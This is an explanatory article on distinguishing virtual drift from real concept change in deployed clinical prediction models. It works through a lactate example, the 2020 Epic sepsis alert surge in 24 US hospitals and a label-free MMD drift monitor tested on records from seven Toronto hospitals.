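# Distinguishing virtual drift from real concept change in deployed clinical time-series models

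## What virtual drift and real concept change are

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis, transfer to intensive care or death. A clinical time-series model repeats this estimate throughout the stay. For example, every hour it might take the latest window of vital signs, laboratory results and treatments and return the risk that the event will occur within a set period. Developers fit the model to past admissions with known outcomes. Hospitals then often run it as a locked model, meaning that nobody updates its parameters. Meanwhile, wards open and close, laboratories buy new analysers, treatments improve and epidemics arrive.

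Two quite different things can go on underneath such changes. Write X for the recorded inputs in a window and Y for the outcome, also called the label, against which someone later checks the prediction. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which patients and measurements appear, and how often. P(Y|X), which the model estimates, is the probability of the outcome given the recorded inputs. Virtual drift, or covariate shift, is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Real concept change, also called real drift or concept shift, is a change in P(Y|X). It is "pure", a term from *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015), if P(X) stays the same. Mixed drift is a change in both P(X) and P(Y|X) at the same time.

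A hospital that opens a geriatric ward will see more 85-year-olds. If an 85-year-old with given readings has the same risk as before, the change is virtual drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) illustrates real concept change with a new strain of an illness, after which the same symptoms imply a different probability of disease. A better treatment also causes real concept change, because fewer patients with the same admission readings die. An epidemic can cause both at once, called mixed drift, by bringing in new kinds of patients and changing the risk that a given fever implies. US hospitals using sepsis alerts faced such an epidemic in spring 2020.

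Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs in patients with and without it, P(X|Y), stays the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the example of seasonal influenza. More people have flu in January than in July, but a person with flu looks much the same in both months. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X), the same cough is more likely to mean flu when flu is more common. Label shift therefore normally changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), and under the definitions above it is a special case of mixed drift.

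### One outcome rate, three explanations

For example, a model might have a single input, blood lactate, which tends to rise in severe illness. Low-lactate patients make up 80% of admissions and have a 5% risk of the outcome. High-lactate patients make up the other 20% and have a 40% risk. Suppose the model has learned both risks exactly. The overall outcome rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%.

A year later the outcome rate is 22.5%. Admissions may have shifted to an even mix while the risks stayed the same, since 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%. Or the mix may be unchanged while the risks have risen to 15% and 52.5%, since 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 52.5% = 22.5%. Label shift can also produce the same figure.

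| Situation | High-lactate share | Risk, low lactate | Risk, high lactate | Outcome rate | Old model's average prediction | Old model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 20% | 5% | 40% | 12% | 12% | 0.77 |
| Virtual drift | 50% | 5% | 40% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.75 |
| Real concept change | 20% | 15% | 52.5% | 22.5% | 12% | 0.67 |
| Label shift | 25.6% | 10.1% | 58.7% | 22.5% | 13.9% | 0.77 |

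The outcome rates within each lactate group can therefore show the type of drift, but the overall rate alone cannot. Under virtual drift, the group rates stay at 5% and 40%. If they instead became 10% and 20% with the mix unchanged, the overall rate would still be 12%, so a steady overall rate does not rule out real concept change.

The last two columns concern calibration and discrimination, the two standard ways of judging a clinical model, which *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) discusses together. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates, so 40% of the patients to whom a model assigns a 40% risk should have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic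 curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on ranks, so it does not measure calibration. Under label shift, the AUROC in the table does not change, although the model now predicts an average risk of 14% when 22.5% of patients have the outcome. Under virtual drift, the AUROC falls slightly, although every predicted risk is still correct.

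Error rates can be even more misleading. Suppose the hospital raises an alert for every high-lactate patient. At release, the alert or its absence is wrong for 16% of patients. Under virtual drift that figure rises to 32.5%, even though the model's predicted risks are exactly right. Under real concept change it rises only to 21.5%, even though both predicted risks are wrong. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, call the connection between a model's loss and real drift "rather vague" and dependent on the kind of model and the setup. The example supports their view, and it is a reason to be as cautious about drift detectors that use errors as about those that use inputs.

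### Where the terms come from

*Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) contains an early use of the term "concept drift". It describes STAGGER, a program that learned categories from examples, one at a time. A wrong prediction could be due to ordinary noise, or the concept itself might be "beginning to drift", as when rabbits' coats change colour with the season and a fox has to revise its idea of prey.

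The distinction between real and virtual drift appeared in 1993 in Widmer and Kubat's *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking*. They called drift "real" only when the world itself changed, as when fashions or the meanings of political words change. Virtual drift occurred only in the computer's model of the world, and could arise because the training examples came in a skewed order or the description left out relevant features.

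Later authors kept the terms but defined them differently. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, trace how "virtual drift" went from meaning a change in inputs that forces a model update to meaning a change that leaves P(Y|X) unaltered. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines it by an unchanged P(X|Y) instead. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) places label shift under virtual drift, while Webb and colleagues list "prior probability shift", a common synonym for label shift, among the names for a change in P(Y|X). Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) collect the competing names in tables in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*. For instance, some authors use "concept shift" for a change in P(Y|X), and others use it for any sudden change.

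Even a survey that states the modern definitions can misapply them. Khan and Sadaoui give credit-card fraud as an example of mixed drift, with customers' holiday spending as the real part and fraudsters' new tactics as the virtual part. By their own formulas, these labels look reversed, because holiday spending mostly changes the inputs, while new tactics change what a given transaction implies.

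Two loose usages matter most for clinical work. Wan and colleagues deliberately drop the requirement that P(Y|X) stay fixed under covariate shift, so a report of covariate shift in their sense does not rule out a change in risk. Some writers use "concept drift" for any fall in performance. By that definition, the even lactate mix, where the error rate doubled but the model remained correct, would be a worse case of concept drift than the change that made both risks wrong.

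### Why unlabelled data cannot show a pure change in risk

Labels arrive late, so if the outcome is death within 14 days, nobody can score today's predictions for two weeks. Because of this label delay, hospitals are tempted to monitor only the inputs and the model's outputs, which is called label-free monitoring. A typical detector compares a reference window of older data with a recent window and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) built a detector of this kind in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, and they state at the outset that without labels it can catch only virtual drift and mixed drift.

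No test on unlabelled records can detect a pure real concept change better than chance, because P(X) is by definition the same before and after. The model's outputs, and anything else a program might compute from those records, depend only on X, so their distributions stay the same too. In the lactate example, the hospital sees 80% low and 20% high in both periods, and the model returns 5% and 40% in the same proportions. A test that gives false alarms 5% of the time when nothing has changed will also raise an alarm 5% of the time after the change, however many patients it covers. Records from later in the stay may contain traces of the outcome, such as an order for a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), but a monitor that uses them is using a partial label.

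Mixed drift sets off an input detector only by changing P(X), so the alarm does not show whether the risks have changed too. Suppose the high-lactate share has risen from 20% to 25.6%. From the same unlabelled data, an analyst would calculate an expected outcome rate of 13.9% assuming virtual drift, or 22.5% assuming label shift. The data provide no basis for choosing between these assumptions, and Dolin and colleagues concede that an unchanged P(Y|X) is "typically unverifiable in practice without explicit testing".

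Hinder and colleagues attach to each record the time T at which it arrived. If T and the inputs X are statistically dependent, the inputs have drifted. If the label Y still depends on T once X is known, the relationship between X and Y has changed. Testing for this second dependence requires labels.

### The distinction depends on what the hospital records

P(Y|X) sounds like a fact about disease. It is a fact about disease averaged over everything the record leaves out. If U stands for an unmeasured cause, then

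P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,U=u) P(U=u|X), summed over the values u.

Suppose that high-lactate patients have a 65% risk if they carry a certain infection and a 15% risk if they don't, and that the hospital has no test for the infection. If the share who carry it rises from half to three quarters, the overall risk among high-lactate patients rises from 40% to 52.5%, the figure in the table's row for real concept change. Neither the patients' biology nor their risk given infection status has changed. If the hospital had recorded the infection, this shift in infection rates would have counted as virtual drift.

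Widmer and Kubat listed a missing relevant feature as one source of *virtual* drift, but the modern definition classes its effect as real concept change. Their paper *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* describes a system that learned to recognise overloaded machines in a computer cluster from queue lengths alone. The true rule depended on the workload, which varied and which the system could not observe, so the same queue lengths implied overload at one time and not at another.

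In a clinical counterpart, Wan and colleagues compared sleep measurements in the general population with those in patients referred to a sleep clinic for suspected apnoea. Prediction performance was still not equivalent when they selected members of the general population who matched the clinic's patients on every measured characteristic, because some of the factors that lead a doctor to refer a patient had not been measured. A finding of real concept change is therefore relative to the set of variables recorded. It shows that the model's risk estimates are out of date, but not whether the cause is new biology, new treatment or an old cause that nobody recorded.

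### When virtual drift does harm

If a model had P(Y|X) exactly right everywhere, its predicted risks would stay correct under virtual drift. Real models only approximate P(Y|X), and they do so best where training data were plentiful. Cossu and colleagues classify virtual drift by where the new inputs fall.

In "zoom-in" virtual drift, the inputs concentrate in a region that was sparse in the old data. Suppose a high-lactate group contains three patients with moderately raised values, who have a 30% risk, for every one with very high values, who has a 70% risk. The average risk is 40%, and a crude model predicts 40% for everyone in the group. If patients with very high values come to make up half of the group, its observed risk rises to 50% and the model underestimates it, even though the risk at each lactate value hasn't changed. An investigator who compared only "low" and "high" patients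 would see the rise from 40% to 50% and mistakenly report real concept change. Checking rates within groups works only when the groups are fine enough, which requires many labelled patients.

In "expansionary" virtual drift, the inputs enter a region that the old data did not contain, as when a hospital uses a model built on adults for children. Outside the old data's support (the range of inputs it contains), the model extrapolates, and nobody can test empirically whether P(Y|X) has changed because there is no earlier rate to compare with. By convention, Cossu and colleagues call the drift virtual if the rules for the previously observed inputs still hold. This is a reasonable way to label the drift, but it doesn't show that the model works for children.

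Zoom-in drift and expansionary drift need different remedies. Importance weighting makes the input mix of the old cases match the new one by giving a case with inputs x the weight w(x) = P_new(x)/P_old(x). For the move to an even lactate mix, each old low-lactate case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each high-lactate case 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The reweighted old data then have an outcome rate of 22.5%, which is what the hospital should see if only the inputs have changed. Any gap between this forecast and the observed rate points to a change in P(Y|X), so the weights are useful for diagnosis as well as for refitting a model after zoom-in drift. By the usual formula for effective sample size, however, 1,000 old cases weighted this way carry only about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. Where P_old(x) is zero, the weight is undefined, so expansionary drift calls for new labelled patients.

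Recalibration adjusts a model's output risks or threshold without relearning how it uses the inputs. The simplest form shifts the model's intercept, which multiplies the odds of every prediction by one constant. Wan and colleagues call this the conventional response to a change in prevalence, but note that the new prevalence is hard to estimate accurately in practice. In the lactate table, an intercept shift fully corrects label shift because both groups' odds rose by the same factor, 2.13. After the real concept change, the odds rose 3.35-fold in low-lactate patients and 1.66-fold in high-lactate patients. A single constant can raise the average prediction to the correct 22.5%, but the model then predicts about 12% for low-lactate patients, whose true risk is 15%, and about 64% for high-lactate patients, whose true risk is 52.5%.

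Retraining refits the model on newer labelled data and can relearn the relationship between inputs and outcome. The type of drift determines whether to discard the old cases. After a real concept change, the old cases describe a relationship that no longer holds. They may still be valid after virtual drift, which is why *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) advises against the common practice of resetting the model. Discarding valid cases does the most harm in hospitals with few recorded outcomes.

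### What time series add

Most drift statistics assume independent observations. Tan and colleagues list independence among the conditions of their test, and Dolin and colleagues list it for every two-sample test in their catalogue. Hourly windows from one patient violate this assumption. A patient who stays five days contributes 120 windows, many of them nearly identical. By the standard formula for clustered samples, m windows per patient with correlation ρ inflate the variance of an average by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 120 and ρ = 0.5, a set of 12,000 windows from 100 patients carries about as much information as 200 independent windows. A detector that treats all 12,000 as independent will mistake the chance arrival of a few unusual long-stay patients for drift. Drawing one window per patient avoids this, as does resampling whole patients when setting the alarm threshold.

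Whether P(X) shifts also depends on the unit being classified. Webb and colleagues note that a diagnostic model classifies a patient's presentation rather than the patient, since one person may have a condition on one visit and not on the next. In a time-series model the unit is smaller still, a window of data within a stay. Long stays supply more windows than short ones, so a new discharge policy can shift P(X) across windows even if the same patients are admitted.

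Sources disagree on whether seasonal change counts as drift. Hinder and colleagues classify it as "reoccurring" drift, whereas *Learning from Data Streams* treats a regular cycle of warm summers and cold winters as part of the concept rather than drift. For a hospital, the dispute amounts to a choice of reference window. A detector that compares January with the preceding July will raise an alarm every year. Comparing January with the previous January largely cancels out the respiratory season, but the reference data are older. Season can also be a hidden context. If the same cough implies a different risk in winter and the model has no calendar input, P(Y|X) changes twice a year. Adding the month to X can turn that recurring real change into a predictable change in the inputs.

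The last complication is that clinicians decide what to measure. They order a lactate test because a patient worries them, so the existence of a result is informative whatever its value. Suppose clinicians test 30 of 100 patients. Nine of the 30 have the outcome, as do three of the 70 untested patients. For a model that uses the presence of a test as an input, being tested implies a 30% risk. Then the hospital makes the test routine on admission. If the same 100 patients were all tested, the same 12 would have the outcome, and being tested would imply a 12% risk. Both P(X) and P(Y|X) would have changed, which is mixed drift, even though the patients had not. Wan and colleagues mention changes in testing policy as a source of covariate shift, which is correct in their broad sense of the term, where the risks can change too. A hospital that took the term in its narrow sense, where P(Y|X) stays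 fixed, would keep trusting risks that were out of date.

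## Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals in spring 2020

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model is designed to predict it from the electronic health record. Epic Systems, which sells the record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes that version as a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who headed the University of Michigan's clinical AI committee, explained in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant as the percentage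 chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's inpatient wards used an alert threshold of 6.

The model was weak before the pandemic. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, and a patient who set off an alert had only a 12% chance of sepsis during the rest of the stay. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis. Singh attributed the gap to Epic's label. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and the clinician's first intervention to decide when it began.

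In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts. Nurses had reported far too many, at levels that Singh said "felt untenable".

### Counting the alerts

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' reports against model scores from four health systems: the University of Michigan, NYU Langone Health in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. The data ran from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020. Because the epidemic reached the hospitals at different times, the researchers aligned each hospital's data to its own first COVID-19 case. They applied an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

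The main comparison is between the week that began 21 days before the first case and the week that began 21 days after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The last column below shows what that share would have been if the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts and daily alerts had stayed at 953.

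| Week beginning (days from first case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share alerting | Share if only non-alerters had left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 13.9% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | 14.7% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% | 14.6% |

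The fall in patient numbers could therefore have raised the share to at most 953/6,634, or about 14%. At least 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker or different patients, or from changes in what staff measured and recorded. If the 3,525 patients who left had triggered alerts at the usual 9% rate, about 330 alerts would have gone with them, leaving about 740 to explain.

The timing supports this. In the week beginning on day 7, the fall in patient numbers was enough to account for the whole rise in the share. From day 14 to the week beginning on day 35, patient numbers fell by only another 5%, while daily alerts rose by 44%. Long stays may have contributed to the rise in alerts, since a patient who scores above the threshold every day for three weeks adds 21 alerts. The share generally rose in the larger hospitals, but the results were more mixed in the smaller ones.

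The first version of the model had fixed coefficients and the researchers kept the threshold fixed, so only a change in the inputs could have raised the alert rate. The shift was therefore virtual drift or mixed drift, not a pure real concept change. Alert counts cannot distinguish between those two, and Wong, Cao and colleagues state that they did not evaluate the model's accuracy. A score of 8 in April may have corresponded to the same risk of sepsis as in January, or a much lower one.

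### Which kind of drift each explanation implies

Wong, Cao and colleagues think that cancelled elective surgery and higher average acuity (how ill the patients are) can explain the rise in the share. Patients in hospital for planned operations tend to be less ill, so cancelling those operations removes mostly low scores. This is virtual drift only if the risk at given readings stays the same, which it might not. Someone recovering from a hip operation may have a fast pulse because of pain. If the model has no input for the operation, such patients lower the average risk for a fast pulse, and once they are gone the same pulse means a higher risk. That would be a real concept change by the definitions used here.

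Higher acuity is also virtual drift if it only means that more patients had bad readings. The researchers note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed transfer to intensive care. If this explanation is right, the extra alerts were as reliable as earlier alerts for patients with similar readings.

COVID-19 can cause fever and rapid breathing without any bacterial infection, so if the label is bacterial sepsis, the same readings would imply a lower risk than before. The inputs changed as well, so this would be mixed drift. If the label also counts sepsis caused by the virus, the risk might have held steady or risen. The choice of label affects many patients. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, studied five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022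 and found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of hospitalisations with a positive test.

Changes in care could also have raised scores. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues warn in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* that when laboratory tests become part of a routine set of orders, they may artificially inflate patients' risk scores. The first Epic model also used antibiotics as an input. If doctors gave antibiotics to COVID-19 patients as a precaution, an antibiotic order became weaker evidence of sepsis, which is again mixed drift.

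### What labelled data would show

To separate these explanations, an analyst would need each patient's scores and a sepsis label defined the same way before and during the epidemic. The analyst could then compare the rate of sepsis at the same score in both periods. The positive predictive value, or the share of alerts that prove correct, is a poor substitute because it also depends on the mix of scores. Suppose that scores of 6 to 10 carry an 8% risk of sepsis and higher scores a 20% risk. If two-thirds of alerts are in the lower band, 12% of alerts are correct. If acuity rises and two-thirds are in the higher band, 16% are correct, although the risk in each band has not changed.

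AUROC can also fall when the mix of patients changes, so a lower value does not by itself indicate real concept change. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested how well the second version of the Epic model predicted sepsis within eight hours. They found an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to the narrower range of risk among sicker patients, which makes them harder to rank. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the first version also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A hospital that had just sent its healthier patients home should therefore expect a lower AUROC even if the drift were only virtual.

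Splitting the data by COVID-19 test result would also help. The virus would be the likely cause if, at each score, patients who tested negative had the same sepsis rate as patients in 2019 and those who tested positive had a lower rate. Equal rates at every score would favour virtual drift but not prove it, because opposite changes can cancel out among patients with the same score.

The hospitals probably had enough data to detect a change in risk among alerted patients. About 880 alerted patients from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 12% to 8%, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The 24 hospitals were recording more than 880 alerts every day, although many came from the same patients on successive days.

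Researchers did run this kind of check on another model, which predicted death or mechanical ventilation in COVID-19 patients. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* covers 2,892 new admissions to the six hospitals used in the original validation. Discrimination fell only modestly, but the positive predictive value dropped, probably because both outcomes had become rarer. This pattern, which alert counts alone could not have revealed, is roughly what label shift would produce. The researchers suggest that models from early in the pandemic may keep their discrimination if they are recalibrated.

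### The dataset-shift account

The best-known explanation of the Michigan pause is in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, including Singh. They define dataset shift as underperformance caused by a mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. The term covers virtual drift, real concept change and any mixture of them, but only when performance suffers.

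They make two claims about Michigan. The first is that changes in patients' demographic characteristics caused "spurious alerting", which on its own suggests virtual drift. The second is that the shift "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", which is a real concept change. Together the claims describe mixed drift. This is medically plausible, but the letter gives no measurements for either claim, and calling the alerts spurious requires knowing how many of the patients had sepsis. Four months later Wong, Cao and colleagues, again including Singh, wrote only that the increase "could have resulted from dataset shift". This wording fits the evidence better, but *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, still repeats as fact that demographic shifts triggered spurious alerts.

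The letter is more useful as a checklist of the causes of dataset shift, which it groups into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. It pairs each cause with ways to recognise and correct it. When a new treatment such as statins makes a cardiovascular model miscalibrated, the letter recommends retraining on data from after the treatment was adopted. When a disease becomes more or less common, it recommends recalibrating first and retraining if necessary. These two recommendations roughly match the remedies for real concept change and label shift, respectively.

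An example in the supplement shows how a label can change without any change in patients' illness. After the US Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, "effectively overnight", while reported mortality among patients with a sepsis diagnosis fell. This would have been a real concept change for a model whose label came from billing codes, as the first Epic model's did.

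### Why pausing can come before diagnosis

Finlayson and colleagues list temporary deactivation and retraining as possible responses to unexpected events such as a new disease, and say that the choice depends on the cause. Michigan acted before establishing the cause, and there is a good case that it was right to do so.

An alert is worth sending if the benefit of catching sepsis early outweighs the staff time it takes from other patients. Staff time became much scarcer in April 2020, regardless of what had happened to the model. Wong, Cao and colleagues write that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short, and that many sepsis workflows assume a bacterial infection. If one alert in eight is correct, nurses must assess eight patients to find one case, and a 43% rise in alerts means 43% more assessments. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) supports the argument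 for considering staff capacity with Epic scores from 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals. In its analysis, thresholds that ignore capacity are suboptimal, and an algorithm with a higher AUROC can do less good once capacity is taken into account.

Pausing the alerts could harm patients if the alerts were helping. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of sepsis-related death in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. They also warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases. However, the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the first version did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests. Many of its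 correct alerts probably concerned patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Michigan did not have that result in 2020, but in hindsight it suggests that the pause did little harm.

A pause is also easy to reverse. A hospital can hide the alerts and keep computing the scores in the background, so that labelled data accumulate for the comparison described above. Raising the threshold would also have cut the number of alerts, but without labels the hospital could not have known how many sepsis cases it would miss. After virtual drift, the hospital can bring back the same model once staffing allows, but after a real concept change it should recalibrate or retrain the model first. Michigan eventually resumed its alerts, since Wong, Currey and colleagues report that all their study sites, including Michigan, were using first-version alerts until they switched to the second version.

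### The revised model

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and the new version beat the old one at every site. False alarms remained common, with sepsis in only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters when thresholds were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Scores therefore can't be compared directly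 between hospitals, and a repeat of the 2020 study would have to compare risks within each hospital before pooling the results.

Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy silently at Mass General Brigham for 198,494 encounters in 2024 and checked the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of encounters had sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 or 0.94 respectively. An analyst who used one definition before an epidemic and another during it could easily mistake the difference for real concept change. The researchers also calculated the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve each week for almost six months and found no drift. Neither measure tests calibration, which was relatively poor.

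The unit of analysis matters just as much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested an untuned copy of the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were correct when each patient was judged by their highest score, but these fell to 0.62 and 4% when each hourly score was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The usual patient-level method takes the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis in patients who develop it, but from the whole stay in patients who don't. Most patients without sepsis had short stays, with few chances to trigger a false alarm, which raises the measured performance. If an epidemic lengthens those stays, the measured performance will fall even if each score still corresponds to the same risk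 of sepsis.

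## Monitoring without outcome labels in seven Toronto hospitals

Counting alerts, as researchers did for the 24 US hospitals, is a crude way to check whether a model's outputs have changed. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues built a formal test of the same kind and used it to decide when to update a model. The study covers 143,049 adults who spent at least 24 hours in hospital on general medicine wards between January 2010 and August 2020, at five academic and two community hospitals. It simulated deployment on past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions.

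The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. Its 91 inputs include laboratory results, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative details, which the researchers averaged over 24-hour steps across 144 hours. Starting a day after admission, the model estimated daily the patient's risk of dying in hospital within 14 days. Its AUROC varied with the diagnosis, from 0.87 for infections to 0.77 for cancers and 0.75 for a group of mostly palliative patients.

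The label leaves out deaths after discharge. If hospitals began sending more dying patients home, the recorded risk of death for the same readings would fall. That would be a real concept change, even though nobody's illness had changed. Because deaths were rare, the researchers gave them extra weight in training, which normally pushes a model's outputs above the true risks. None of their performance measures tests calibration.

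### From a patient's record to a p-value

Each patient's record contains 546 numbers (91 inputs at each of six daily steps), and statistical tests that compare two samples lose power as the number of dimensions grows. The Toronto monitor therefore compares the model's outputs instead of the full patient records. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting simulated changes in image data and found that this approach worked best overall.

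The next step measures how far apart the old and new outputs are. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), as Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it, is the largest gap between the two samples' averages that any function from a chosen class can produce. In practice, analysts calculate it with a kernel k(a,b), a function that scores how similar two values are:

MMD² = E[k(s,s′)] + E[k(t,t′)] − 2E[k(s,t)]

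Here E means the average, s and s′ are the outputs for two randomly chosen old cases, and t and t′ are the outputs for two new ones. A common kernel is exp(−(a−b)²/σ), which equals 1 when the outputs a and b are identical and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it also detects a change in spread when the average stays the same.

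In the lactate example, the model's only outputs are 5% and 40%. Suppose the kernel gives these two values a similarity of 0.5. At release, two random patients have the same output 68% of the time, so their average similarity is 0.84. After the move to an even lactate mix, the average is 0.75, both for two new patients and for an old patient paired with a new one. MMD² is then 0.84 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.09. The pure real concept change leaves the mix of outputs unchanged, so MMD² is 0.

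Samples differ slightly by chance even when nothing has changed, so the monitor needs a p-value. Rabanser and colleagues obtain one with a permutation test. The analyst pools the old and new outputs, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD, repeating the process perhaps 999 times. If four of the 999 random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original one, p = (1 + 4)/(1 + 999) = 0.005.

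Subasri and colleagues repeated the comparison daily over a rolling 14-day window, a length they chose partly because the average stay was just under two weeks. The period from March 2019 to August 2020 contains 537 such windows. Even without drift, a threshold of p < .01 would produce about five alarms, and p < .05 about 27. These false alarms would tend to come in runs because neighbouring windows share 13 of their 14 days. Rabanser and colleagues left such correlated streams as an open problem.

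The researchers chose this combination of model outputs and MMD after testing several alternatives on data they had altered by adding random noise to the inputs or swapping features. In *Failing Loudly*, by contrast, MMD on model outputs detected only half of the simulated shifts with 1,000 new images, while simpler tests run separately on each output detected 70%. Which detector performs best evidently depends on the changes it is tested on.

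### The assumption behind the black box estimator

Subasri and colleagues call the reduction to model outputs a "black box shift estimator". The name comes from Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), who designed the estimator in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* for the more ambitious task of estimating how common a disease is now, without waiting for diagnoses. In their example, a pneumonia model is trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and flags 5% of patients in January.

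Their solution assumes label shift, so that patients with pneumonia look the same in both months and the model flags the same fraction of them. The same goes for patients without pneumonia. If q is the unknown new outcome rate, then

new share flagged = q × P(flag | outcome) + (1 − q) × P(flag | no outcome)

The two probabilities on the right come from old labelled data, so the hospital can solve for q. Suppose the lactate model flags every high-lactate patient. At release, it flags 66.7% of patients who go on to have the outcome and 13.6% of those who don't. If the flagged share of all patients rises from 20% to 25.6%, the equation gives q = 22.5%, which is correct under label shift.

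The equation's estimate can be badly wrong if its assumption fails. When virtual drift raises the high-lactate share to 50%, the equation gives an outcome rate of 69%, but the true rate is 22.5%. The Toronto monitor avoids this error because it only tests whether the outputs have changed and does not estimate a new death rate.

Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, provided the model's outputs are informative enough about the outcome, the distribution of outputs changes if and only if the outcome rate changes. Without label shift, a change in outputs implies only a change in inputs, so the absence of an alarm from the Toronto monitor does not show that the death rate is steady.

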